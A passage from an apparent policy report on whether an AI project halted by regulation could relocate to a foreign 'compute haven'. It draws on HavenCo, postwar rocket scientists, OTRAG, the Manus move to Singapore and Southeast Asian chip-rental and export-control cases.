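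This is evidence against the industry's claim that regulation in general sends computing abroad. It has little bearing on halt orders, because a firm can comply with a data law by computing at home, which a halt order forbids. The study counts sites but doesn't measure their size. Kässi and Lehdonvirta warn that a country can gain data centres through data laws and still depend on others for frontier AI chips.

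### Why a laboratory would move more slowly

Before the ban, many miners already moved their machines around China every year in search of cheap hydropower, and Sichuan province's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 rainy season, according to Rauchs. Mining machines work independently of one another, so their owner can plug in a few hundred wherever there is power and start earning. Frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together, which usually means building a data centre first. A project moving its chips out of the United States would also need an export licence from the US government.

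An AI project would also be harder to hide than a crypto mine. China's underground crypto miners used small, scattered sites and off-grid power. A similar setup might be enough to keep a finished model running after a halt order, but not for a large training run.

A laboratory would also have more trouble with staff. A depositor can move money without leaving home, and a mining farm can hire technicians locally, but a laboratory would have to persuade scarce researchers to emigrate, and they would want to know how long the host would tolerate the project. Kazakhstan cut off its miners seven months after legalising mining, and a laboratory's data centre would probably still be under construction after that long.

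## Historical cases: a data haven at sea and states that hired foreign rocket scientists

A handful of companies and scientists have taken controversial technical work to a foreign host while other governments tried to stop them. None of these cases involved AI or a halt order, but each host had to weigh the value of its guests against the trouble they brought. The cases are useful to compare by what the host wanted, what pressure other states applied, who ended up with the technology and how the arrangement ended.

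### HavenCo on Sealand

Sealand is an anti-aircraft platform that Britain built seven miles off its coast during the Second World War. Its deck measures 120 by 50 feet. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and proclaimed himself its prince. In 1968 a British court acquitted him of firearms charges because the platform was outside territorial waters. However, neither Britain nor the United States recognised it as a state.

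In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs installed servers on Sealand and opened HavenCo, which offered to store data beyond the reach of any other country's courts. Grimmelmann (2012) pieced together the company's history in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, using company papers, British government archives and the founders' own accounts. The founders had first tried Anguilla, a Caribbean island where gambling and pornography were illegal and a court order could close a company. On Sealand they banned little besides spam, hacking, laundering drug money and child pornography. They predicted that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year.

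The Bates family wanted money, and the founders promised them large cash payments and some of the shares. The family also wanted other countries to recognize Sealand as a state, which later made them cautious about what they would host.

HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites, and hosting there cost around ten times as much as on land. Grimmelmann gives several reasons why so few customers came. Moving data offshore does not protect a company whose managers stay behind, because a court can order them to produce the data and jail them if they refuse. Gambling sites had to register in a country to take payments there, and they usually rented servers there too. Much of what HavenCo would host was also legal somewhere more convenient. American companies could host hate speech that European countries restricted, and European companies could host gambling that the United States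 restricted. Professional criminals could rent an ordinary server with a stolen credit card.

Most of this carries over to AI, including the exposure of managers who stay at home. If only one state had ordered a halt, the project might not need a special haven, since it could move to any country with chips and no such rule. It would need a true compute haven only if most of the suitable countries had adopted the restriction.

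HavenCo also depended on outsiders for its internet connection. The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and then the company running the service went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, causing a two-month outage without any government action. The satellite link that HavenCo used instead was about as fast as a good home connection of the time. A chip supplier's commercial failure could likewise hurt a compute haven as badly as an embargo.

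Britain took no action against HavenCo, but the fear that it might limited what the company could host. In 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, proposed to stream films from Sealand, using DVDs he had bought and showing each film to one customer at a time. An adviser warned the Bateses of bad publicity, and they refused, fearing that the United States would get Britain to put pressure on them. Ryan Lackey, the founder who ran the servers, complained that he had more restrictions than an American internet provider. In terms of the host's decision rule, Sealand either overestimated q, the chance of punishment, or could not risk being punished, and its hope of recognition gave it more to lose.

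Lackey agreed in November 2002 to hand control of HavenCo to Sealand, which was to restructure the company's debts and issue shares. By his account, the ruling family broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept personal computers he had left behind and owed him $220,000. Roy's son Michael Bates disputes this, arguing that he too had put a lot of time and effort into HavenCo and received almost nothing. The company carried on under much stricter rules, and its website went offline in 2008, leaving Sealand's rulers with servers that were by then worth little.

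Lackey could hardly sue, because a ruling that held Sealand liable for the seizure would have destroyed the claim to sovereignty that HavenCo's business depended on.

Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu had earlier attributed HavenCo's failure to governments' power over banks and other go-betweens. Grimmelmann considers that explanation incomplete and concludes that "HavenCo failed not from too much law, but too little". The company needed a host that was strong enough to resist other states and bound by its own laws. Sealand, a platform with a handful of residents and an all-powerful prince, met neither condition. *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, a version of the argument written for the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says that no business is secure where the government can change the law at will.

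However, the takeover came after the business had stagnated. With ten customers, HavenCo would probably have failed even in a well-governed country. Its history is better evidence that a lawless host can seize a guest's property than that the seizure ruined HavenCo. A working frontier AI project would be a far more tempting target than HavenCo was.

### German specialists in the United States and the Soviet Union

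After Germany's defeat in 1945, both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the engineers behind the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. Neither faced pressure from a home state, because Germany was under occupation. The two programmes show how much a host can gain from foreign experts, and how far that depends on whether the experts came willingly.

Operation Paperclip brought more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians to the United States. They came on contracts, though many had poor prospects at home, and American officials played down the Nazi records of some to get them in. Their families followed and many became citizens, so the United States kept the people as well as the technology. The best known, Wernher von Braun, led development of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon in 1969.

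The Soviet Union took German specialists by force. In September 1946 its government ordered the removal of equipment from German arms factories, and officials listed 2,200 specialists to deport, including 1,250 in aviation, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*. Early on 22 October soldiers came to their homes and told them to pack. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* describes half-asleep families hearing the news, and a promise of a five-year contract, through an interpreter. The contents of entire factories followed by train. Most of the Germans were very well treated in the Soviet Union, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*, and they typically worked there for four to eight years, though many did not get home until 1958.

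Only a small part of the group worked on rockets. RussianSpaceWeb gives the number as 177, based on Russian records, while other counts are as high as about 300. Of the 177, 24 had doctorates and 136 went to NII-88, the new Soviet institute for rocket research. Sergei Korolev, who became the chief designer of the Soviet space programme, did not want the Germans. His colleague Boris Chertok recalled that Korolev saw them as possible competitors.

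The Soviet Union used the Germans to help it master the V-2, and its own engineers then took over. Von Braun's team was still building American rockets more than twenty years after it arrived. Coercion explains only part of this difference. The Americans also gave their Germans more responsibility and let them settle. A state with strong engineers of its own, such as China, might likewise learn from an arriving AI team for a few years and then take over its work. A host with few AI researchers would need the team for longer and have more reason to keep it content.

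### Egypt's rockets and Iraq's supergun

From about 1960, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, hired West German engineers to build ballistic missiles. Some of them had worked on Germany's wartime rockets. In July 1962 Egypt test-fired several missiles, and Nasser claimed they could reach any target south of Beirut, which would include all of Israel.

Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, targeted the engineers and their suppliers. Heinz Krug, whose Munich company supplied the programme, disappeared in September 1962. Two months later a letter bomb maimed the secretary of a leading engineer, and a parcel bomb killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested two men working for Israel who had threatened an engineer's daughter. The head of the Mossad resigned soon afterwards in a dispute over the campaign.

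West Germany was reluctant to forbid its citizens to work abroad, so it coaxed many of the rocket scientists home with job offers. Most had left Egypt by the mid-1960s. Egypt kept the factories and the rockets, but its engineers never solved guidance, so the rockets had little military use. Egypt later relied on Soviet missiles.

Gerald Bull's case is closer to that of a fleeing project, because he left a country that had punished his work. Bull, a Canadian artillery designer, served a few months in an American prison for illegally exporting arms to South Africa, then moved to Brussels in the early 1980s. In 1988 Iraq hired him for Project Babylon, to build an enormous cannon that he hoped could fire satellites into orbit. Iraq was probably more interested in the cannon's military uses, and Bull was also helping with Iraq's missiles.

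In March 1990 someone shot Bull dead outside his flat in Brussels. Nobody has been convicted, and suspicion has fallen mostly on Israel. A few weeks later British customs officers seized sections of the barrel that British companies had made for Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors destroyed what remained. Iraq never had the full-size gun. It got much more from the long-range howitzers based on an earlier Bull design, which it had already bought and used against Iran.

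Neither Nasser nor Saddam Hussein gave up his foreign engineers. Both leaders badly wanted weapons and were already on poor terms with the state most alarmed by the work. Other governments had more success targeting the engineers and suppliers. An AI laboratory's staff could be just as vulnerable, most obviously to a good job offer or prosecution at home (threats of force against hosts are discussed later, with the draft treaties). The missing guidance system and the seized barrel sections also show that the lack of one part the host cannot make can delay a whole project, as a lack of advanced chips could delay an AI project.

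### OTRAG in Zaire and Libya

The closest match to a fleeing AI company is OTRAG (Orbital Transport- und Raketen-Aktiengesellschaft). Lutz Kayser, a rocket engineer from Stuttgart, founded it in 1975 with money from private investors. He planned to launch satellites cheaply by bundling many simple, mass-produced units instead of building one complicated rocket. West Germany had no empty region to launch from, and German rockets were a sensitive subject after the Second World War.

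A fellow businessman introduced Kayser to Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire (today's Democratic Republic of the Congo). According to Al Jazeera's *Space cowboys*, Mobutu leased Kayser a remote area of 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea. OTRAG brought in most of what it needed, and OPS Journal describes a subsidiary that flew second-hand Argosy cargo planes between Munich and the site. Zaire supplied land and permission, and in return Mobutu could expect rent and presumably some prestige, since he came in person to watch the third launch.

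Governments on both sides of the Cold War opposed OTRAG. *The dictator's rocketeer* (2025), a study of Kayser and his company, gives opposition from West Germany, East Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union at least as much weight as OTRAG's technical failings. These governments worried that the rockets were missiles in disguise. The study adds that cheap private launches would also have broken the superpowers' hold on spaceflight. A state that presses a host to expel an AI project might similarly have a commercial interest in the project's failure, and the host would probably notice.

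US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance personally asked for an assessment. The reply, the CIA's *West German Rocket Firm OTRAG* (1978), included what was said to be a copy of the lease, which a Paris magazine had printed the previous August. Wilder claims also circulated. A *Penthouse* magazine press release, preserved in the CIA's *Penthouse News Release on German Missile Range in Zaire*, alleged that West Germany had taken over 100,000 square miles, more than twice the area of the lease, and was secretly testing cruise missiles there. NZPA-Reuter's *Attack ‘aims to end rocket tests’* relayed an unsourced claim by the London *Observer* that East Germans were directing the fighting then under way in Zaire, apparently to stop the tests.

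Reason's *African Deception* (1978) doubted the missile story. American aerospace publications had covered OTRAG's design since early 1976, and *Aviation Week* had published a detailed technical article on it, but this openness did not help the company much. Satellite launchers and missiles share most of their technology, so outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. They would find it at least as hard to tell what a data centre was training, so a host might come under pressure over work that nobody was doing.

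OTRAG's second rocket flew successfully in May 1978, but the third nosedived in June as Mobutu watched. The Americans, Soviets and French used the failure to press him harder, according to The Week's *How a German firm and African dictator tried to launch satellites* (2020). He told Kayser that the company could stay but could not launch any more rockets. A few months later, some of its German scientists died in a boat accident on the Luvua river, and OTRAG left in April 1979.

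Money may also have changed Mobutu's mind. OPS Journal reports that the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, promised him another 100 million marks in development aid. Al Jazeera mentions only pressure, so the offer is less certain than the expulsion. If Schmidt made the offer, West Germany bought out a host much as Elsayyad and Konrad's high-tax country buys out a haven. Mobutu had little reason to refuse, because the rocket had failed.

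Their model also predicts that closing havens one at a time can go wrong, and OTRAG did find another host. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, invited Kayser to use the Sahara, and the company launched its first rocket there in early March 1981. A West German government spokesman called its work a cause of "particularly deep concern", according to a press article translated in JPRS's *Near East/North Africa Report*. The article concluded that OTRAG was now building military missiles for Libya.

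Western intelligence services reached a similar view. Libyan officers ran much of the operation, according to the reports cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *German rocketmaker halts operations in Libya*. The company denied that its space programme was a cover for selling arms to Libya, Pakistan, Iraq or anyone else, but it halted its Libyan work in December 1981.

The states that had driven OTRAG out of Zaire over a doubtful missile programme now faced a more credible one in Libya. Gaddafi depended much less than Mobutu on Western goodwill, so they had less to threaten him with, and he had a clearer military use for the rockets. A coalition that persuaded a cautious country to expel an AI project could likewise end up with a project that was harder to control, if a bolder government was ready to take it in. The coalition would do better to settle where the people and equipment would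 go before forcing them to leave.

Accounts differ on when Gaddafi seized OTRAG's equipment in Libya. Al Jazeera reports that he did so after the West German government ordered the company to stop in 1987, when Kayser and his colleagues could have faced criminal charges at home if they had continued. OPS Journal dates the seizure to 1982, which fits better with the halt reported in December 1981. The West German government could not make Gaddafi expel the company, but it still had legal power over German citizens.

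Libya tried to build its own missiles from the equipment and failed. Al Jazeera says this was because Libya lacked Kayser's blueprints and expertise. Yet Kayser stayed in the country for another decade, teaching rocket science at a university in Tripoli. He may have declined to help, or the rockets may never have been good enough. Model weights would be more useful to a host that seized them than the equipment was to Libya, since the host could run the model without the people who trained it.

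In 1987 a group of Western governments and Japan set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, which set common limits on exports of missile technology. *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight* (2025) describes it as a direct response to the kind of risk OTRAG had raised. The regime came twelve years after Kayser founded OTRAG, and two countries had already hosted him by then.

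### Paying scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its weapons scientists were suddenly poor, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq, Libya or North Korea would hire them. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994, and a sister centre opened in Kyiv. The centres paid scientists to do civilian research at the institutes where they already worked. The Moscow centre alone supported tens of thousands of people.

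The scheme paid scientists who had not yet left, so nobody had to threaten or pay the states that might have taken them in. No mass departure followed, but it is hard to say how much the centres contributed. Many scientists would have stayed anyway for their families, their language or their pensions, and some governments that wanted them may have been unable to offer much. The payments did not end the weapons work, since many recipients kept their old jobs and did the civilian research alongside.

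A government that halted an AI project could try something similar by paying its researchers to work on safety or on permitted uses of AI. This would be expensive, because leading AI researchers are rich and other employers bid for them, whereas a modest grant made a real difference to a Russian physicist in 1994. But the government would need to keep far fewer people, perhaps a few hundred who know how to run a frontier training project. The pay would be most likely to keep researchers who wanted to continue their careers, and would do little to stop a founder determined to finish a particular model.

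The scheme also depended on Russia's consent. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, and the Moscow centre later moved to Kazakhstan.

### Why these cases may mislead

These cases are a poor sample for judging how often such arrangements collapse. HavenCo courted reporters, OTRAG launched rockets that foreign governments could watch, and the hunt for Egypt's engineers reached the courts and newspapers. A host that quietly took in a small team and never quarrelled with it would have left much less for historians to find, whereas failures produce lawsuits, seizures and bitter memoirs. Paperclip, the great success, is famous partly because the host was a superpower that no longer needed to hide it.

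Timing is a further reason for caution. Rockets take years to become useful, which gave other governments time to act before the host had much to lose by giving in. Suppose a host expects to expel its guest after T years, and the guest's work brings in b a year but only after a delay of d years. The host then collects

b × (T − d), if T is greater than d, and otherwise nothing.

The table uses invented delays and assumes expulsion after three years.

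| What the guest brings | Delay (d) | Useful years before expulsion |
|---|---|---|
| A rocket programme | 5 years | 0 |
| A plan to train a new frontier model in a data centre not yet built | 2.4 years | 0.6 |
| A finished AI model and a host with enough chips to run it | 3 months | 2.75 |

The middle row allows two years for construction and about 145 days for the training run. The rocket cases are a fair guide to such a project, because suppliers and allies would have a long time to change the host's mind. They are a much worse guide to a project with a finished model, which could be earning money or helping the host's army within months. If the host had copied the weights by then, it could expel the project and keep using the model.

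## An AI company that moved to Singapore and was pulled back

Manus is the best-documented case of an AI company that moved abroad under regulatory pressure. It makes an AI agent, a program that does tasks such as research or website building with little human help. The company moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to the American company Meta. China then forced the two companies to undo the sale.

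### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Xiao Hong founded Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, in China in 2022. Chinese state media praised Manus as a symbol of national innovation when it launched in March 2025, according to an AFP timeline published by A News. That spring the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at almost $500 million.

The United States objected first. It restricts investment in Chinese AI companies, and it opened an inquiry into Benchmark. In mid-2025 Butterfly Effect laid off dozens of staff in Beijing and Wuhan, moved its core staff to Singapore and blocked Chinese users. A source told AFP that the company had planned to send only a small team to deal with the United States, but moved all its operations mainly because of the inquiry. *新加坡谈Manus* (2026), in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, gives the same reason.

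Manus therefore left China to escape an American rule, not a Chinese one. Beijing reportedly approved the move (Semafor, *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong*, 2026). In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying the company for a reported $2 billion. The move seems to have worked as far as Washington was concerned, since one of the largest American companies felt able to buy the whole business.

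### How China undid the sale

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began reviewing whether the sale complied with its rules on exports and foreign investment. In March the authorities summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao from Singapore to Beijing and barred them from leaving China, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Star's *Beijing blocks US$2bil sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (2026). On 27 April the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to cancel it.

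China's hold over the founders was probably its strongest leverage, because China could use it without help from Singapore's courts or police. If Xiao and Ji had stayed in Singapore, China would have had to ask for their return or put pressure on their relatives and investors. The leaders of a project that had fled a halt order would presumably refuse such a summons, but their engineers might be less willing to give up ever going home.

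Beijing also had a legal basis for the order. AFP reports that Butterfly Effect was still registered in China, although Caixin says it had closed its Chinese operating business. The order relied on 2021 rules for reviewing foreign investments. Under those rules, Meta could count as a foreign investor in a Chinese company even though the staff were in Singapore.

A cleaner legal break might not have saved the sale. Kam (2026) argues in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge* that Chinese regulators cared about where the early research took place, who built the product and whether the sale would transfer Chinese know-how. A company cannot change any of that by registering elsewhere. The commerce ministry's review of technology exports gave Beijing another possible ground for acting, but the order came from the investment-review office.

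The buyer, Meta, was also exposed to pressure from China, where it earns billions of dollars a year in advertising revenue, according to Semafor. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", but it did not fight the order. An AI project's investors, customers and cloud suppliers may likewise do business in its home state, which can put pressure on them even if it can't reach the project itself.

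Undoing the sale was awkward because it was already complete. Manus staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and Manus's earlier investors had received their money, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. At the start of June, Meta cut off Manus's access to Meta's internal data, while the founders looked for money to buy the company back. Manus announced in August that it would soon be independent again, and on 1 September it announced that it was operating independently, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

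China got the sale of Manus reversed in about four months, although the company's headquarters and core staff were abroad. But China demanded only that reversal. Manus kept adding features to its product during the dispute, and its annualised revenue reached about $500 million by June, up from $100 million at the time of the sale, according to The Information, as cited in AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The founders would have had more reason to resist an order to stop work.

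Manus also built its agents on models that other companies had trained, and it needed no large cluster of its own. A frontier laboratory that moved would have its weights and chips in the host state. If the home state then detained its founders, the remaining staff could keep training models, provided the host let them.

### Who owns Manus now

The founders and investors bought the company back, according to AFP, cited in Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026). On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund joined. All five are Chinese or invest mainly in China.

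The size of each owner's stake is not public. In July the Chinese technology company Tencent was reportedly in talks to become the largest shareholder (Dina, 2026, *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder*), but there has been no confirmation that it did. Manus has also considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

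But Manus still has its headquarters in Singapore, where the two founders who had been unable to leave China have since appeared at a product launch, according to Realtid's *Efter stoppad Meta-affär*. The company is also building teams to make products for the Chinese market. Beijing reversed the sale to an American company but left the move to Singapore largely alone, which suggests that it cared more about who owned Manus than about where it was based.

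The founders still did reasonably well. Press reports put Manus's value at about $4 billion, twice what Meta paid, though the company has not confirmed any figure. But its revenue had grown faster than its value. Meta paid about 20 times annualised revenue, and $4 billion would be about 8 times. At Meta's multiple, Manus would be worth $10 billion. The loss of American buyers may explain part of the gap, but investors often pay a lower multiple as a company grows, and shares in Chinese AI companies also fell steeply in 2026.

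### What Singapore said

Singapore's government made no public comment for ten weeks after the order. On 6 July Chee Hong Tat, the minister for national development, said it had not needed to comment because China's action had broken no Singaporean law. He added that a technology company's home government, not Singapore's, decides whether the company may move to Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). He said Singapore respects the national security concerns of both China and the United States.

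A compute haven would have to take almost the opposite position. But Chee was speaking at a Singapore-China forum, where a minister was unlikely to criticise China. There is also no public sign that China asked Singapore to do anything. His remarks are therefore good evidence that Singapore will not defend a company in trouble with its home state, but weaker evidence on whether it would close a data centre or hand over a founder if that state asked.

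The host's decision rule helps explain Singapore's caution, because one start-up brings it little income or strategic value compared with what it could lose by offending Beijing or Washington. Semafor describes a city that profits from both sides, with ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in one of its prime office towers. On 20 May, about three weeks after the order, Singapore announced AI partnerships with OpenAI, Nvidia and Google (EDB, *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment*, 2026). It would risk these relationships by sheltering a project that either power wanted stopped.

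Kam wants governments in Southeast Asia to screen AI companies before they set up there. They would ask who really controls a company, where its core technology came from, how it gets chips and whether its staff still have legal duties to another state. Her main concern is disguised ownership, but the same questions would make it hard for a fleeing project to arrive unnoticed.

### China's new controls

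China's next measures covered money, technology and people. In April regulators told AI companies, including Moonshot AI and StepFun, not to accept American capital without government approval, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Star. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) reported that regulations in force since 1 July let officials supervise an overseas investment throughout its life and, for the first time, explicitly link such investment to national security. A lawyer Lim and Loo interviewed expected AI companies to ask for more approvals than they needed, because nobody was sure when approval was required.

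In October the government proposed export limits on certain AI tools, including large language models and agents. An account linked to state television soon announced that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed the procedures for releasing their models openly and authorising their use abroad, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). It also said that companies could keep offering their models to foreigners over the internet, even if those models were on the restricted list.

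Under the draft, a Chinese company could sell a restricted model's answers abroad but would need permission to send the model itself. The American directive to Anthropic instead stopped foreigners from using two models that the company still controlled. China's approach is better suited to preventing relocation because it covers the model itself, but it is hard to enforce when staff can copy the files. It also doesn't stop the spread of a model that the government has already let a company publish.

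The controls on people may matter more. In late 2026, Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* said that several recent arrivals in Singapore had mentioned reports that China had extended its travel restrictions on AI researchers and executives to their relatives. If the reports are right, a researcher who left might have to leave family behind, which would give the state leverage over the researcher abroad.

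Some companies have responded by tying themselves more closely to China. Semafor reported in May that Moonshot AI and StepFun were among those considering whether to give up their overseas holding companies. By late 2026, some prominent AI companies hoping to list in China had moved their holding companies to the mainland from places such as the Cayman Islands, according to Hindustan Times.

### Founders who still leave

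Soon after the order, Chong, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, predicted that some founders would now take their ideas abroad from the start. In *China’s blocking of Manus-Meta deal might not send the message it intended*, Chong argued that this would be a bigger problem for China than the loss of Manus.

Hindustan Times describes founders doing just that. Some arrive in Singapore with little more than an idea, giving up the grants and subsidies they could have had in China. Others choose co-founders who are not Chinese citizens. One company registered in Singapore makes software for reading text in images. It has Chinese and Singaporean managers, and contractors in Chengdu, China, do most of the engineering. The managers believe the company would be worth ten to fifteen times more in the United States than in China.

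If a founder leaves before starting a company, Beijing has no sale to cancel or model to hold back, but the founder also brings the host country no model weights or team. The company with engineers in Chengdu has more to offer, which is also why China could still disrupt it.

Nobody appears to have counted these departures. Ellen Cheng, who hosts a podcast with Chinese AI founders, told Lim and Loo in June that the founders she works with were largely unfazed by the new investment rules, though they knew they still had to obey Chinese law on the export of data and talent. She works with people who want to go abroad, so she may hear less from founders the rules have deterred. Hindustan Times also cites a Carnegie China study of 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that Singapore was the fifth most common place for leading Chinese AI researchers to do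 postgraduate study. Many stay on to work, so Singapore has a pool of skilled people, but this does not show that more have come since the Manus order.

Most of the founders in these accounts want American capital and a larger market. China's AI companies are in a price war at home, and shares in MiniMax and Zhipu, another developer, have fallen by 91% and 85% from their highs for the year. But some founders blame the controls, and one called life in China "suffocating", so tighter restrictions may drive out some of the people they are meant to keep.

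Researchers from a halted laboratory could leave in the same way, one at a time, and regroup abroad, though without their weights or chips. The home state would have to stop them individually, before they formed a company it could give orders to. The host state would be dealing with a new local company founded by legal immigrants, and Chee's remarks about companies leaving their home country do not cover that case.

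## Trade and enforcement records from Southeast Asia's data centres

Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia have profited from American limits on selling AI chips to China, because Chinese companies rent the chips there instead, though these companies are not fleeing a halt order. In November 2026 the United States, which supplies the chips, moved to end the rentals, putting the host countries under pressure.

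### What Malaysia and Singapore earn

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. In the first nine months of 2026 its government approved data-centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), more than a third of all approved investment, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Much of the construction is in Johor, a state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, largely because of the electricity they use, and Johor benefited.

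These totals overstate Malaysia's gain, because much of the money pays for imported chips and machinery. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated how much the new American restrictions could slow the economy. In its worst case, data centres are disrupted for six months and builders postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. That would lower growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, in an economy growing by about 5% a year, though losing the industry permanently would do more damage.

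People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, was trying to play down the American restrictions when he said that the biggest cloud companies in Malaysia are "generally western-dominated" and mostly use the capacity themselves. Both statements could be true if Western companies fill most of the other half, but they are hard to check because Malaysia has not required data centres to disclose their users.

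Half of 1.4 gigawatts could power about five 100,000-chip clusters like the one in the earlier frontier training example. The true number is probably lower, because some of the space holds ordinary servers and a project would need its chips at one site or a few closely connected ones.

Singapore has far fewer chips. Nvidia's 2025 figures attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but only about 1% of the chips were used there, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. A minister explained in CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* that global companies often bill through Singapore but have the goods delivered elsewhere. About 6,000 American companies operate in the city, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Their presence adds to what Singapore could lose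 by sheltering a project that Washington wanted stopped.

### How renting got around the chip controls

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China in the early 2020s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A US rule of October 2023 barred sending advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether that included renting out the chips' computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had earlier advised that its rules did not cover such services because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

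Chinese companies therefore seemed free to rent chips in Malaysia that they could not buy in China. Head Topics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* states that data centres in the region could legally serve the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until November 2026. BIS now disputes part of this, maintaining that the 2023 rule always applied if a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia allowed its cloud partners in the region to do up to 49% of their business with Chinese customers, just under that threshold.

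American rules left a gap that the hosts could use without defying anyone or passing a special law. Malaysia required no licence to import AI chips and did not check who used them. A compute haven could begin in much the same way, if a host keeps its existing rules when another country adopts a halt.

Washington at first closed only part of the gap. In May 2025, the Commerce Department decided not to enforce an earlier chip rule. About a year later, it said that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries would need licences too. But data centres could keep using the chips they had and getting them serviced, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. A project sheltered in one of these centres could have kept training after its host lost access to new chips.

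### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company founded in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, rents out AI chips. It became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reports cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The company is suspected of diverting chips, or passing them on to buyers in China who could not lawfully receive them.

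American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, cited in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore's police and customs had opened an inquiry in February 2025 into whether several companies had made false declarations about servers. They learned of the American interest only around June, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security asked to inspect Megaspeed's goods and documents in Singapore. The Singapore government helped arrange the inspection.

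The two governments did not cooperate smoothly in their inquiries. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told a conference that investigators had received very little help from Supermicro, the American manufacturer they believed had been involved in the server transactions. Singapore also complained that American agencies gave it limited information. The two governments were on friendly terms and examining the same company, and they would find it harder to cooperate over a project that the host wanted to keep.

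The case became a scandal in November 2026, after reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Jensen Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so American suppliers now need a licence to send them controlled goods, which the department will normally refuse. The six include Megaspeed's parent company, its Malaysian and Thai subsidiaries, and an Alibaba-owned company in Singapore that had a financial arrangement with one of them.

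The accusations had reached different stages by the start of December 2026.

| Accusation | Where it stood |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Under criminal investigation in the United States; Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls |
| Companies made false declarations about servers | Under investigation in Singapore |
| Alice Huang gave Singapore's police inaccurate information | Established by the police, who gave her a stern warning; she may not re-enter Singapore |
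| Alice Huang is a Chinese spy | An American suspicion that China calls "groundless"; Singapore did not investigate her for spying |
| Megaspeed acted against US national security or foreign policy interests | A US government finding, and the legal basis for the Entity List decision, but not a court verdict |

Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and count its chips. It says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

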